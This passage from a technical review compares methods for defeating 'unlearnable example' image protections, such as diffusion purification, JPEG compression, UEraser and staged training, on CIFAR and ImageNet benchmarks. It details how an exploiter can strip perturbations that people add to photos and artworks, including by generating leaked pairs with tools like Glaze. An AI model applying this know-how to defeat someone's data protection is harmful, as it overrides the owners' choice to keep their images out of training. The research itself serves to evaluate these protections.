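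The paper's mismatched runs help to estimate how much exposure to the test images matters. With a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-100, which had not been exposed to the CIFAR-10 test images, the guided method still reached 92.1% on EMN-protected CIFAR-10 and 89.1% on LSP. The default runs scored 1.0 and 3.3 points higher, with the advantages of exposure to the test images, a closer surrogate and fine-tuning. If none of the three lowered accuracy, exposure to the test images accounts for at most those gains. Gains of that size are enough to make the ranking of two purification methods uncertain, but they are very small compared with the rise from 21.2% to 93.1%.

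Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025) got similar results in *BridgePure*, where they independently reran both methods as baselines for their own. They protected 40,000 CIFAR-10 pictures in nine ways. AVATAR restored accuracy to between 87.9% and 91.4%, compared with 94.0% for clean training. The guided method restored it to between 90.4% and 92.1% for eight of the nine protections. Several figures differed by two or three points from those in the original papers. AVATAR's accuracy on LSP, for example, rose from 85.7% to 89.1%, so LSP no longer stood out as the hardest protection to remove.

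Against the ninth protection, the one-pixel shortcut (OPS), the guided method reached only 58.6%, compared with 87.9% for AVATAR. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 39.1% and 60.7%. The guidance itself is the likely cause. It assumes that the protected picture is close to the original everywhere, but OPS may change its single pixel by any amount. Restoring that pixel's natural colour means moving it far from its protected value, and the squared-distance correction pulls each pixel back in proportion to how far it has moved. The correction is therefore strongest at the pixel that most needs to change.

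Jiang and colleagues also tested protections aimed at contrastive learning, in which a network learns features from unlabelled pictures by matching altered copies of the same picture. For one common version of this training, their method raised accuracy on protected CIFAR-10 from 44.9% to 86.6%, compared with 90.4% for clean pictures. They then tested 3,680 training photographs of cats and dogs, protected at twice the usual budget. The matched surrogate was only the 3,669 test pictures, and accuracy rose from 17.9% to 46.0%, close to the 48.3% for clean pictures. A few thousand matched pictures can therefore be enough, although the method is designed to start from a diffusion model already trained on a larger collection, which is also outside data.

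### Outside data from a different source

Both groups then changed the surrogate. Dolatabadi and colleagues protected CIFAR-10 and purified it with diffusion models trained on four other datasets: CIFAR-100; ImageNet-10, which contains the ten ImageNet categories most similar to CIFAR-10's; all of ImageNet, shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels; and a copy of CIFAR-10 that already carried TAP perturbations. They also used the model trained on all of ImageNet to purify protected SVHN and CIFAR-100.

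Jiang and colleagues chose surrogates by how much their subjects had in common with the protected pictures. For high similarity, they used CIFAR-100 to clean CIFAR-10. CIFAR-100 has no category for dogs, but it has foxes and raccoons, and they argue that every CIFAR-10 category has a similarly close relative in CIFAR-100. For medium similarity, they used CIFAR-10, which has no people, to clean CIFAR-100, which includes babies, boys, girls, men and women. For low similarity, they used the house numbers of SVHN to clean both. They trained these diffusion models from scratch, without fine-tuning, on as much data as in the matched runs.

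The next table combines the two sets of results for EMN and LSP, the only protections that both groups tested with mismatched data. "Guided" is the method of Jiang and colleagues, and a dash means nobody ran that combination.

| Protected dataset | Diffusion model trained on | AVATAR, EMN | AVATAR, LSP | Guided, EMN | Guided, LSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | (no purification) | 24.9 | 10.8 | 21.2 | 15.0 |
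| | CIFAR-10 | 91.0 | 85.7 | 93.1 | 92.4 |
| | ImageNet at 32 × 32 | 90.2 | 83.0 | – | – |
| | CIFAR-100 | 87.8 | 79.5 | 92.1 | 89.1 |
| | ImageNet-10 | 83.8 | 75.9 | – | – |
| | SVHN | – | – | 89.3 | 85.6 |
| | CIFAR-10 with TAP | 64.0 | 75.0 | – | – |
| CIFAR-100 | (no purification) | 2.1 | 1.4 | 14.8 | 4.1 |
| | CIFAR-100 | 65.7 | 58.5 | 70.9 | 68.7 |
| | ImageNet at 32 × 32 | 67.1 | 58.3 | – | – |
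| | CIFAR-10 | – | – | 66.9 | 66.0 |
| | SVHN | – | – | 52.9 | 54.1 |
| SVHN | (no purification) | 9.1 | 10.6 | 13.9 | 7.3 |
| | SVHN | 93.8 | 83.8 | 94.7 | 93.3 |
| | ImageNet at 32 × 32 | 94.8 | 83.1 | – | – |

Every unprotected surrogate dataset undid most of the protection on CIFAR-10, even SVHN, which consists of pictures of house numbers. The SVHN result supports the critics better than the matched results do. A model can't learn to classify dogs and trucks from house numbers, so it must have learned that from the protected pictures. The objection that an exploiter with plenty of similar pictures has little use for the protected ones therefore doesn't apply here.

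### Closeness, breadth or a better model

Dolatabadi and colleagues conclude that the gap to matched performance narrows as the diffusion model's data gets closer to the protected data. Their results don't fit this conclusion well. ImageNet-10 consists of ImageNet categories chosen for their resemblance to CIFAR-10, so its subjects should be closer to CIFAR-10's than those of CIFAR-100, which has no dogs. Yet ImageNet-10 did worse than CIFAR-100 against all seven protections they tested.

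The quality of the diffusion model better explains that result. A common measure of quality is the Fréchet Inception distance (FID), which compares a model's generated pictures with real ones, and lower is better. The ImageNet-10 model had an FID of 17.3, against 4.9 for the CIFAR-100 model. The difference may be due to the amount of training data, since ten ImageNet categories contain at most about 13,000 pictures, roughly a quarter of the size of CIFAR-100's training set.

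The drops in accuracy also fit this explanation. Replacing the CIFAR-100 model with the ImageNet-10 model lowered accuracy by 3.0 to 4.0 points, whichever protection was used. If the ImageNet-10 model had been failing to remove perturbations, the drop should have varied, since some perturbations are much harder to remove than others. Because the drop was steady, it seems more likely that the model slightly damages every picture it redraws. Purifying clean CIFAR-10 pictures with each model and training on the results would test this directly.

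A low FID doesn't guarantee good recovery either. FID measures how faithfully a model reproduces its training pictures, and reproducing them faithfully is a disadvantage when they carry perturbations. The diffusion model trained on TAP-protected CIFAR-10 had an FID of 4.1, better than the CIFAR-100 model's, yet it recovered only 35.1% on TAP and 60.2% on REMN. It fell short of the matched model by between 11 points (on LSP) and 56 points (on TAP). It probably adds TAP-like texture to whatever it cleans, which would hurt recovery even for pictures that originally carried another protection.

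Dolatabadi and colleagues dismiss that scenario as too extreme, because it would require protectors to perturb nearly all the data on the web. They are right about a fully protected surrogate, but neither group tested the more realistic case in which, say, a tenth of the surrogate's pictures are protected. An exploiter who scrapes similar data from the same social network as the protected data could well end up with such a mixture.

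On CIFAR-10, the broad ImageNet model came within 3 points of the matched model for each of the six protections tested. On the other two datasets, it beat the matched model for every protection except LSP, by 1.2 to 1.9 points on CIFAR-100 and by 0.2 to 2.5 on SVHN. ImageNet contains many animals and vehicles, so it is both broad and similar to the CIFAR datasets. It has no category of house numbers, but the model trained on it still usually did better on SVHN than the one trained only on house numbers.

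Breadth may not be the cause, because the ImageNet model also came from a newer training method. It reconstructed clean CIFAR-10 pictures more accurately, which suggests that it was the better denoiser. The experiment can't show whether this was due to the million varied pictures or to better engineering.

The runs by Jiang and colleagues are a cleaner comparison because they aimed to change only the source of the data and keep the amount constant. Closeness did help in these runs, where CIFAR-100 was a better surrogate than SVHN for protected CIFAR-10 by 2.8 points on EMN and 3.5 on LSP. But SVHN is also much narrower than CIFAR-100, so the comparison separates closeness from model quality but not from breadth.

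A purifier may not need to model the subject of a picture in much detail, since the late denoising steps that it runs mostly adjust texture. It does need to model how edges, fur, metal and sky tend to look in small photographs, which it can learn from many collections. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are especially good substitutes for each other because both come from 80 Million Tiny Images and have the same resolution and the same flaws from shrinking, so the mismatch that the papers describe between them is only in their categories. The house numbers in SVHN have plainer surfaces and harder edges, and Jiang and colleagues observe that pictures purified with the SVHN model keep their main features but look more blurred.

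If this account is right, "similar" data means roughly "ordinary photographs of about the same size", which would make holiday pictures harder to protect. The experiments provide little evidence about drawings, medical scans or satellite images, whose texture is unlike that of photographs, because every dataset used consists of photographs.

### What guidance contributes to the tolerance

Jiang and colleagues guessed that guidance makes the method tolerant, but they did not test this by running the SVHN model without guidance. A comparison across the two papers offers weak support, since their diffusion models also differed. When AVATAR's surrogate changed from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100, accuracy fell by 3.1 points on EMN and 6.2 on LSP. The same change lowered the guided method's accuracy by 1.0 and 3.3 points.

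The diffusion model trained only on SVHN house numbers may defeat EMN merely because it blurs and smooths the images, as many cruder tools do. EMN is easy to defeat, and converting the same protected images to greyscale, which needs no outside data, gave 93.0%. LSP is a harder test. Greyscale conversion gave 82.5% there, against 85.6% with the SVHN model and 89.1% with the CIFAR-100 model, so just over half of the gain over greyscale comes from using the closer surrogate.

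An exploiter also needs a minimum amount of outside data, though the exact amount is uncertain. For plain purification of EMN-protected CIFAR-10, 10,000 pictures worked almost as well as AVATAR's 50,000, but the 2,000 that Wang, Hu and colleagues used were far too few. The training recipes also differed, but a model trained from scratch probably needs between 2,000 and 10,000 pictures to work well enough. An exploiter who fine-tunes an existing model can probably use fewer.

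Some other methods are much more sensitive to the source of the outside data. Wang, Lu and colleagues train a model on leaked pairs, pictures that the exploiter holds in both protected and unprotected form. With 4,000 pairs from CIFAR-10, accuracy for EMN-protected CIFAR-10 reached 93.9%. With 4,000 pairs from CIFAR-100 instead, accuracy was 63.9% for EMN and 30.2% for REMN, but still 90.3% for LSP. LSP adds the same kind of regular blocks to any picture, so a model can learn to remove them from pairs in another dataset, whereas EMN and REMN fit their patterns to the pictures they protect. A general denoiser avoids this problem because it learns what clean pictures look like, without training on the perturbation.

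### Fine distinctions need closer data

The same surrogate can be nearly good enough for one dataset and poor for another. With a diffusion model trained on SVHN, the guided method closed 92% of the gap between unpurified and clean accuracy on EMN-protected CIFAR-10, but only 60% on CIFAR-100. SVHN's house numbers are equally unrelated to both datasets, whose images are the same size and kind.

The difference is that CIFAR-100 is harder to classify than CIFAR-10. CIFAR-10 mostly requires distinctions that are still easy to make in blurred images, such as telling a frog from a truck. CIFAR-100 requires a network to distinguish oaks from maples and boys from girls, which depends on details that a poorly matched model smooths away. Purification loses more accuracy on CIFAR-100 even with matched data. The choice of surrogate also matters more there, since using CIFAR-10 instead of SVHN to clean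 EMN-protected CIFAR-100 raised accuracy by 14 points.

How similar an exploiter's outside data must be therefore depends on the classifier's task. Almost any photographs are enough for broad categories, but for fine ones the data must show the details that separate them. Recognising individual people requires very fine distinctions, so the CIFAR-10 results may not carry over to faces.

The difference between the two CIFAR datasets could also reflect breadth. CIFAR-100 covers a hundred categories and CIFAR-10 only ten, so CIFAR-100 should be the more useful surrogate. The EMN results are consistent with this: replacing the matched surrogate lowered the result by 1.0 points when CIFAR-100 replaced CIFAR-10, and by 4.0 points when CIFAR-10 replaced CIFAR-100. But CIFAR-100 is also the harder classification task, which would produce the same asymmetry, and no experiment here separates the two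 explanations.

### The price of purifying clean pictures

An exploiter usually doesn't know which scraped pictures carry a perturbation, so they may have to purify all of them. Purifying clean CIFAR-10 pictures with AVATAR lowers accuracy by 4.3 points, which raises the error rate from 5.5% to 9.8%.

Whether purification is worth the accuracy it loses depends on how much of the data is protected. In the mixed-data test by Huang and colleagues, with 80% of CIFAR-10 protected, training on all the data without purification gave about 87% accuracy. Purifying the whole set should give 90% or 91%, so purifying helps the exploiter. If only 1% of the pictures are perturbed, a network trained on all of them without purification will score close to 94%, and purifying them would lower its accuracy. Few people perturb the photographs they put on the web today, so a scraper who wants a general classifier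 has no reason to purify.

That changes when protection covers a whole category, because the exploiter then has no clean pictures of it to use instead. Dolatabadi and colleagues tested this by protecting four of CIFAR-10's ten categories, each with a different method, in five combinations. They purified all ten categories with the broad ImageNet model, without using information about which category had which protection. Networks trained on the purified pictures recognised the protected categories again.

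Benchmark accuracy may also understate the damage. People who train classifiers routinely rotate training pictures or shift their colours so that the network copes with variation, while people who train diffusion models avoid such changes because they want natural-looking output. *Diffusion or Non-Diffusion Adversarial Defenses* found that purifying pictures with a diffusion model before classifying them lowers accuracy when the colours vary, and that accuracy on clean pictures does not reveal the problem. That finding concerns pictures given to an already trained classifier. A classifier trained on purified pictures could have a similar weakness if purification narrows the range of colours and textures it learns from, but neither AVATAR's benchmarks nor those of Jiang and colleagues would reveal it.

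Choosing how much noise to add is another hidden difficulty for an exploiter. For a new diffusion model, Dolatabadi and colleagues suggest either matching the noise of a setting known to work, step 100, or purifying some clean pictures and stopping before their quality falls too far, for example below 22 decibels. Step 100 came from experiments scored on labelled clean test pictures, which a real exploiter may lack. But they can get round this by protecting some labelled pictures of their own with a published method and tuning the noise on those.

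### Larger pictures

The mismatched experiments all use pictures of 32 by 32 pixels, far smaller than anything people post. At larger sizes, the evidence is thinner. Wang, Lu and colleagues protected 25,000 ImageNet pictures from 100 categories, at 224 by 224 pixels, and purified them with a diffusion model trained on all of ImageNet. They tried four noise levels and kept the best result for each protection:

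| Protection | Unpurified | Purified | Clean training |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMN | 6.8 | 54.9 | 66.2 |
| LSP | 26.8 | 56.3 | 66.2 |
| TAP | 17.5 | 62.0 | 66.2 |

The recovery is large but less complete than on small images, as in AVATAR's experiments on ImageNet-100. The surrogate is again the matched one, and the researchers chose the noise level using results that an exploiter would not have, so the figures probably overstate what an exploiter could recover. On photographs of cars at the same size, they found that this kind of purification blurred the lights, tyres and wheel hubs, which are needed to identify a car's exact model.

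More recent work at high resolution has varied the model rather than the data. *Purify Once, Edit Freely* (2026) studies a related protection, perturbations that stop image-editing software from altering a photograph convincingly. Its purifier, EditorClean, is built on a general-purpose image model and removed perturbations made specifically against a different editor of the same broad design. This suggests that a purifier need not share the protector's stand-in model, and that a general model may work on pictures it was never tuned on. The result doesn't show how well an image classifier would perform after training on the cleaned pictures, or how the outcome changes with the purifier's training data.

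Similarity probably matters more for large pictures. They seem likely to need more noise, in which case the diffusion model has to reconstruct shapes as well as texture. A model trained only on house numbers can sharpen the fur in a lightly noised picture of a dog, but it cannot reconstruct a missing ear in the right place. Repeating the SVHN and CIFAR-100 comparison at 224 by 224 pixels, with the same network and number of training pictures, would show how quickly the tolerance for dissimilar data shrinks.

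## Controls: defeats that need no similar data

AVATAR used a diffusion model trained on ImageNet to raise accuracy on EMN-protected CIFAR-10 from 24.9% to 90.2%. Several countermeasures that use no outside pictures also restore most of the accuracy, so this result doesn't show that the exploiter needed the ImageNet pictures. These countermeasures serve as controls for how much accuracy an exploiter can recover without similar data.

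### Compression

The simplest control is ordinary image compression, which takes a few lines of code. *Image Shortcut Squeezing* (Liu, Zhao and Larson, 2023) tested it against 12 protections and restored CIFAR-10 accuracy to 81.7% on average. JPEG compression divides a picture into 8-by-8-pixel blocks, expresses each block as a sum of coarse and fine wave patterns, and rounds the strength of each pattern. It rounds the fine patterns most heavily, so a faint, grainy perturbation mostly disappears. Greyscale conversion replaces a pixel's three colour values with one average, which cancels perturbations that consist mainly of tints. JPEG works well against high-frequency perturbations such as TAP's, and greyscale works well against low-frequency ones such as EMN's.

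Dolatabadi and colleagues ran JPEG compression and greyscale conversion as baselines for AVATAR, with the same networks and training recipe. JPEG gave a test accuracy of 85.0% on AR, 84.7% on EMN, 83.7% on REMN, 83.4% on TAP, 79.3% on NTGA and 69.0% on LSP. Greyscale results varied much more, from 92.1% on EMN, slightly better than AVATAR with a diffusion model trained on the originals, to 35.9% on AR and 9.6% on TAP. An exploiter who doesn't know which protection is present would do better with JPEG.

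JPEG also damages pictures. It lowered accuracy on unprotected CIFAR-10 from 94.5% to 85.0%, while AVATAR lowered it to 90.2%. With JPEG, accuracy on EMN, REMN, TAP and AR is within two points of 85.0%, so JPEG removed almost all the effect of these perturbations. AVATAR scores higher on these four mainly because it damages pictures less, so the diffusion model's knowledge of clean pictures is useful here mostly for repairing the damage that any removal causes.

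LSP is the exception, since JPEG left accuracy 16 points below its own ceiling. This is probably because LSP is made of single-colour blocks 8 pixels wide, the same size as JPEG's blocks. If the two grids line up, the perturbation only shifts each block's average colour. JPEG then stores the shift in one coefficient instead of spreading it over many small ones, so rounding is less likely to erase it. But Qin, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Learning the Unlearnable*, measured 82.7% for JPEG on LSP. Accuracy with greyscale on LSP also varies widely, from 57.1% in Dolatabadi and colleagues' runs to 82.5% in Jiang and colleagues' comparison. How hard LSP is to remove evidently depends on the strength of the blocks or on the training recipe.

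Not every crude distortion works. Gaussian blur, which averages neighbouring pixels, and reducing the number of brightness levels both left accuracy on EMN at about 25%, the same as with no countermeasure. Median blur raised accuracy on TAP to 57.2% but did little for the rest. *Unlearnable Examples Give a False Sense of Data Privacy* reports that common methods for reducing overfitting did no better on REMN, where accuracy was 25.1% with dropout, 21.7% with cutting out patches and 11.2% with blending pairs of pictures. A countermeasure has to disrupt the particular pattern, not just discourage memorising in general.

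Compression can't undo protections that blur the picture instead of adding a pattern to it. One of these, CUDA, applies a different filter to each category of pictures, so the type of blur becomes the shortcut. The exploiter can counter this by sharpening the pictures, which strengthens the edges that the blur weakened. Varying the sharpening strength at random from picture to picture makes the remaining blur a less reliable clue to the category. Sharpening also needs no outside data, but the exploiter has to suspect a blur first.

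### Adversarial training

Adversarial training was the standard countermeasure before purification. With the trainer's shifts limited to 4/255, Qin and colleagues recovered 86.2% accuracy on EMN. On REMN they recovered 49.2%, and Dang, Hu and colleagues measured 48.2% in *Unlearnable Examples Give a False Sense of Data Privacy*. Both REMN results agree with Fu and colleagues' original result.

REMN is designed to account for shifts of this size. An exploiter could make larger ones, but these reduce accuracy. In Qin and colleagues' runs, adversarial training at 4/255 already lowers accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 from 94.8% to 88.7%.

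The result on REMN shows a weakness of adversarial training and doesn't show that outside data is needed. Dolatabadi and colleagues describe AVATAR as the first approach to counter REMN, yet JPEG scored 83.7% in their own table of baselines. REMN was designed to resist adversarial training, but other simple countermeasures still worked.

The published figures for other protections vary a lot. On LSP, Qin and colleagues got 80.2% from adversarial training, and Dang, Hu and colleagues got 22.2%. Qin and colleagues limited the perturbation to an L2 size of 1, while Dang, Hu and colleagues allowed 8/255 per colour value, which permits an L2 size of up to 1.74 on a picture of 3,072 values. The trainer's shifts also differed in kind. Any single figure for how well adversarial training works against LSP therefore mostly reflects the settings used.

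Adversarial training is also slow. In Dang, Hu and colleagues' tests, it took an average of about 5.3 hours across six networks, compared with 0.7 hours for ordinary training and 2.2 to 2.7 hours for Jiang and colleagues' guided purification.

### Transformations that the protector did not plan for

UEraser, the method of Qin and colleagues, keeps the idea of training on the worst case but drops the limit on its size:

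$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{T\in\mathcal{A}}\ \ell\big(f_\theta(T(x)),y\big)\Big].$$

Here $x$ is a protected picture, $y$ its label and $\mathcal{A}$ a set of strong transformations. Each transformation $T$ distorts the picture with a cloud-like random pattern, then applies an operation such as rotation or shearing, and finally swaps the colour channels at random. A person still recognises the dog, but the colour values change by far more than the 8 levels the protector allowed for. For the first part of training, UEraser makes five versions of every picture and trains on the one with the highest loss. After that, it uses one random version to save time.

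On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 reached 93.4% accuracy on EMN, 91.0% on REMN, 93.2% on AR and 85.1% on LSP. When Qin and colleagues trained on the worst of several transformed versions of each image for all 300 epochs, accuracy rose to 95.0% on LSP and 95.2% on EMN, matching ordinary training on clean images. Most of the gain comes from the variety of the transformations. On EMN, the cloud-like pattern and the channel swap together gave 62.2%, adding the third step raised this to 90.8%, and choosing the worst version contributed another 2.6 points.

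Qin and colleagues then tested whether the protector could adapt by remaking the EMN perturbations with UEraser's transformations built into the procedure. UEraser still recovered at least 89.1% accuracy. Building in all three steps weakened the protection even against an exploiter who took no countermeasure, and accuracy rose from 21.2% to 44.3%. The perturbation has to survive so many kinds of distortion that it works poorly against each of them.

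Reruns by other groups make UEraser look less dependable. Dang, Hu and colleagues ran its published code with default settings and got 86.1% on EMN, 67.5% on REMN and only 51.1% on TAP. *A Gradient based Adversarial Augmentation Framework for Mitigating Unlearnable Datasets* (Dang, Sura and Xiong, October 2026) reports 83.9% on EMN, 88.4% on TAP and 89.4% on AR. The 37-point difference on TAP is too large to be chance, and neither paper explains it.

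Dang, Sura and Xiong asked whether an automated search could find better transformations than the three that Qin and colleagues picked by hand. Their method, GAA, first trains a ResNet-18 on the protected pictures until it relies completely on the shortcut. It then freezes that network and uses gradients to search up to 18 standard operations for the combinations that raise the network's loss most. The loss rises sharply only when an operation breaks the shortcut, so the search can identify those operations without clean pictures.

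The search worked less well than the hand-picked set. On EMN, GAA reached 80.0%, against 77.3% for random choices from the same operations and 83.9% for UEraser. When they applied the transformations found on EMN to AR, accuracy was 22.1%, far below the 48.0% of random choices. Searching afresh on NTGA-protected data raised accuracy there from 55.0% to 85.9%, so the exploiter has to repeat the search for each protection. (The paper prints the same figures for TAP as for EMN, for both GAA and random choice, so the TAP figures are probably a slip.)

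GAA also uses some outside data. To stop the search from choosing transformations that ruin the picture, it adds a penalty based on comparing the original and transformed pictures inside a network pretrained on ImageNet. The penalty probably has little effect on the result, but the paper reports no test of GAA without it.

### Learning the perturbation from the protected pictures

D-VAE is a purifier that learns only from the protected data. It uses a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each picture into a short, noisy code and then reconstructs the picture from that code. The code can hold only limited information, so training favors whatever reduces the reconstruction error most. Encoding a sky or the outline of a truck reduces the error far more than encoding a perturbation of 8 levels, so the perturbation tends to get lost. D-VAE also learns a vector for each category and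 uses it to predict the part of the lost detail that correlates with the label. That part is mostly perturbation, and D-VAE subtracts it.

In a 2025 comparison, D-VAE reached 88.8% on EMN and 83.2% on TAP. In AVATAR's worst case, Dolatabadi and colleagues trained the diffusion model on TAP-protected pictures and recovered only 35.1%. Both purifiers were trained only on perturbed pictures. A diffusion model has no bottleneck, so it learns to reproduce fine texture, including the texture a protector added, while D-VAE's autoencoder has too little capacity to keep it. An exploiter without any clean pictures can therefore still purify the data, but needs a different kind of model from AVATAR's.

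Sandoval-Segura and colleagues went after the shortcut more directly. Their orthogonal projection starts from a linear classifier trained on the protected pictures. Such a classifier fits real photographs poorly, so if it fits the protected pictures almost perfectly it must be using the perturbations. Its ten weight vectors, one per category, therefore point towards the shortcut. If the columns of $Q$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span those ten directions, the exploiter replaces every picture $x$ with

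$$x' = x - QQ^{\top}x ,$$

and trains a network on the results. The step removes at most 10 of a CIFAR-10 picture's 3,072 dimensions, which is why it costs little in picture quality.

The method depends on the shortcut being linear, as Yu and colleagues had found for the protections they examined. It should work best when a whole category shares one pattern, because ten directions can't represent a different pattern for each of 50,000 pictures. AR doesn't meet the linearity condition because its perturbations are not linearly separable, as Dang, Sura and Xiong point out, citing Sandoval-Segura and colleagues. They also attribute GAA's failure on AR to this.

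Feature reweighting, which the same group also tested, retrains a network's last layer on clean, labelled images, so it isn't a control in this sense. Even with those images, it did much worse than JPEG compression on both EMN and TAP.

### Catching the network before it finds the shortcut

Dang, Hu and colleagues (2023, revised 2025) began by training a ResNet-18 on protected CIFAR-10 and measuring its accuracy after each pass through the data. For the first three passes, accuracy rose on both the training pictures and the clean test pictures, so the network was learning something real. Then training accuracy rose sharply while test accuracy collapsed. Ye and colleagues saw the same pattern in a single-layer classifier trained on artificial data, which first moved towards the best solution and then drifted away from it.

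Stopping early doesn't exploit this well. When Dolatabadi and colleagues recorded the highest test accuracy at any point in training, TAP reached 67.1%, but AR reached only 38.8%, EMN 27.2% and REMN 21.9%. The network learns little about the real images before it starts relying on the perturbations, so the exploiter has to keep training while preventing that reliance.

Dang, Hu and colleagues then tested which part of the network the perturbation affects. They took a network trained on clean pictures, copied either its first two or its last two blocks of layers into a fresh network, froze the copied blocks and trained the rest on protected data. The network with clean early layers did better. Early layers handle simple patterns of colour and texture, so it makes sense that a perturbation would affect them first and, through them, the later layers.

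Their method, progressive staged training, watches for the moment of capture. After each pass it feeds a sample of protected pictures (1,000 for CIFAR-10) through the network and measures how tightly each category's internal features cluster, compared with the gaps between categories. Real categories separate slowly, so tight clusters early in training suggest that the network has found the shortcut. When the measure crosses a threshold, the method returns to the network saved one pass earlier and multiplies the learning rate of layer $i$, out of $l$ layers, by

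$$\alpha_i=\frac{1}{1+e^{\,l-i/(\beta\tau)}} ,$$

where $\tau$ counts how often the alarm has gone off. The factor is close to 0 for layers below $l\beta\tau$ and close to 1 above, so each alarm practically freezes another share $\beta$ of the network, starting from the bottom. The name suggests a gradual process, but on CIFAR-10 the authors set $\beta$ to one half, and their algorithm then permits just one alarm. The network goes back one pass, freezes the lower half of its layers and trains the upper half.

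This schedule alone gave 82.5% on TAP and 82.1% on both REMN and AR, but 58.6% on EMN and 42.7% on LSP. The full method adds random colour changes and greyscale, then a round of fine-tuning, and reached 87.1% on EMN and 79.7% on LSP. The schedule therefore defeats some protections alone, but much of the improvement on EMN and LSP comes from the colour changes, as expected from the greyscale results.

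Unlike purification, the full method doesn't reduce accuracy on clean data, which matters to an exploiter who can't tell protected pictures from clean ones. A ResNet-18 trained on clean data scored 93.8% with the method and 92.4% with ordinary training. On mixtures of protected and clean pictures, the effect depended on the type of protection. With 80% of CIFAR-10 protected by EMN, the full method scored 92.9% and ordinary training 83.9%. With 80% protected by REMN, the full method did worse, scoring 78.9% against 84.7% for ordinary training.

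Building the countermeasure into the protection backfired here too. When Dang, Hu and colleagues used staged training to generate EMN perturbations, ordinary training on the perturbed images reached 91.6% accuracy, so the images were barely protected.

### How much the outside data adds

The table lists these methods alongside AVATAR with mismatched surrogates, all on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18. The first six rows come from Dolatabadi and colleagues' experiments and are directly comparable. The other rows come from different papers with different recipes. A dash means the cited comparison has no usable figure.

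| Method | Outside pictures | EMN | REMN | TAP | LSP | AR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No countermeasure | none | 24.9 | 20.5 | 7.9 | 10.8 | 12.1 |
| Greyscale | none | 92.1 | 75.8 | 9.6 | 57.1 | 35.9 |
| JPEG | none | 84.7 | 83.7 | 83.4 | 69.0 | 85.0 |
| AVATAR | ImageNet-10 | 83.8 | 82.8 | 82.7 | 75.9 | 84.9 |
| AVATAR | CIFAR-100 | 87.8 | 85.8 | 86.6 | 79.5 | 88.6 |
| AVATAR | ImageNet at 32 × 32 | 90.2 | 88.3 | 89.0 | 83.0 | 90.6 |
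| Adversarial training (Qin and colleagues) | none | 86.2 | 49.2 | – | 80.2 | 81.3 |
| UEraser (Qin and colleagues) | none | 93.4 | 91.0 | – | 85.1 | 93.2 |
| UEraser (rerun by Dang, Hu and colleagues) | none | 86.1 | 67.5 | 51.1 | 80.6 | 74.2 |
| GAA (Dang, Sura and Xiong) | ImageNet, in a penalty only | 80.0 | – | – | – | 22.1 |
| D-VAE | none | 88.8 | – | 83.2 | – | – |
| Staged training, full method | none | 87.1 | 78.9 | 85.1 | 79.7 | 87.5 |

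JPEG alone produces between 81% and 93% of the rise in accuracy that AVATAR achieves with its best mismatched surrogate. The critics are right that these protections fail, but similar data is not the main reason. An exploiter with no clean pictures can defeat most of the protections on CIFAR-10, and a closer surrogate adds only the last few points of accuracy.

Those points also depend on a good surrogate. The small ImageNet-10 model was no better than JPEG on any protection in the table except LSP. On EMN, REMN, TAP and AR, the CIFAR-100 model added 2 to 4 points to JPEG, and the large ImageNet model added about 5. Even the large model did worse than greyscale on EMN. The gain on LSP looks larger, at 7 to 14 points, but it disappears if measured against the 82.7% that Qin and colleagues report for JPEG.

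It is harder to say whether outside data improves on the best methods that don't use it. In UEraser's published results, it beat the ImageNet purifier on all four protections that both papers tested, but it lost on all four when Dang, Hu and colleagues reran it. Staged training trailed the ImageNet purifier by 3 to 9 points in every comparison. Purification has the more consistent record, since Wang, Lu and colleagues reproduced AVATAR's main results to within a few points. That consistency may matter more than the best score to an exploiter who can't check the outcome on clean pictures.

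Most of these methods still rely on a little clean data for that check. Researchers usually choose between JPEG and greyscale, or set the threshold for the alarm, by looking at clean test accuracy. Dang, Hu and colleagues found that 20 clean pictures were enough to choose the settings for staged training, and almost any exploiter can find 20 labelled photographs. With 20 pictures, accuracy can only be measured in steps of five percentage points, which is enough to see that greyscale has failed on TAP but not to rank two methods that both work.

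Outside data helps more when the categories are harder to tell apart. On CIFAR-100, the best compression method in Qin and colleagues' tests gave 54.9% accuracy on EMN, 51.4% on LSP and 57.3% on AR, while AVATAR with the ImageNet model gave 67.1%, 58.3% and 66.4%. Compression removes fine detail, and a diffusion model can add plausible detail back. The UEraser paper reports 71.1%, 68.4% and 69.4% in its own runs, without outside data.

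On larger images, the results are mixed. Dang, Hu and colleagues applied staged training, which uses no outside data, to the first 100 ImageNet categories at 224 by 224 pixels. A ResNet-18 reached 72.2% accuracy on REMN and 79.4% on LSP, compared with 39.8% and 59.9% for AVATAR, whose diffusion model had trained on the original images. On EMN, AVATAR did better, with 72.8% against 40.5% for staged training.

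## Stronger outside knowledge: leaked pairs and pretrained networks

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues described two ways for an exploiter to get past a protection, studying the tool that makes the perturbations or waiting for better models. Researchers have since tried both on unlearnable examples, using outside data each time. In the first approach, the exploiter uses a few unprotected pictures to learn what the protection does. In the second, the exploiter starts from a network that somebody else trained on other pictures, and may never find out that the new ones carry a perturbation. AVATAR instead uses outside data to learn what clean photographs look like.

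### Pairs made with the protection tool

Wang, Lu and colleagues designed BridgePure for an exploiter who has a large set of protected pictures, can run the protection tool without knowing how it works, and has a much smaller set of unprotected pictures from the same source. None of the unprotected pictures is the original of a protected one. They might be photographs the owner posted before using the tool, friends took at a party, or a visitor took of paintings in a gallery. The exploiter runs them through the tool to get leaked pairs. Free tools make this easy. Anyone can run Glaze, which alters artists' pictures to hinder style imitation, and it does not check who owns a picture.

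The exploiter then trains a diffusion bridge on the pairs. An ordinary diffusion model learns the way back from noise to a picture, whereas a bridge learns the way back from one picture to another. Let $x$ be an unprotected picture, $x'$ its protected version and $a$ a position between them, running from 0 to 1. In the default variant of BridgePure, the picture at position $a$ is

$$x_a=(1-a)\,x+a\,x'+\sigma\sqrt{a(1-a)}\;\epsilon ,$$

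where $\epsilon$ is random noise and $\sigma$ sets its strength. The noise vanishes at both ends. Training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\ \lambda(a)\,\big\|s_\theta(x_a,x',a)-\nabla_{x_a}\log q(x_a\mid x,x')\big\|^2 ,$$

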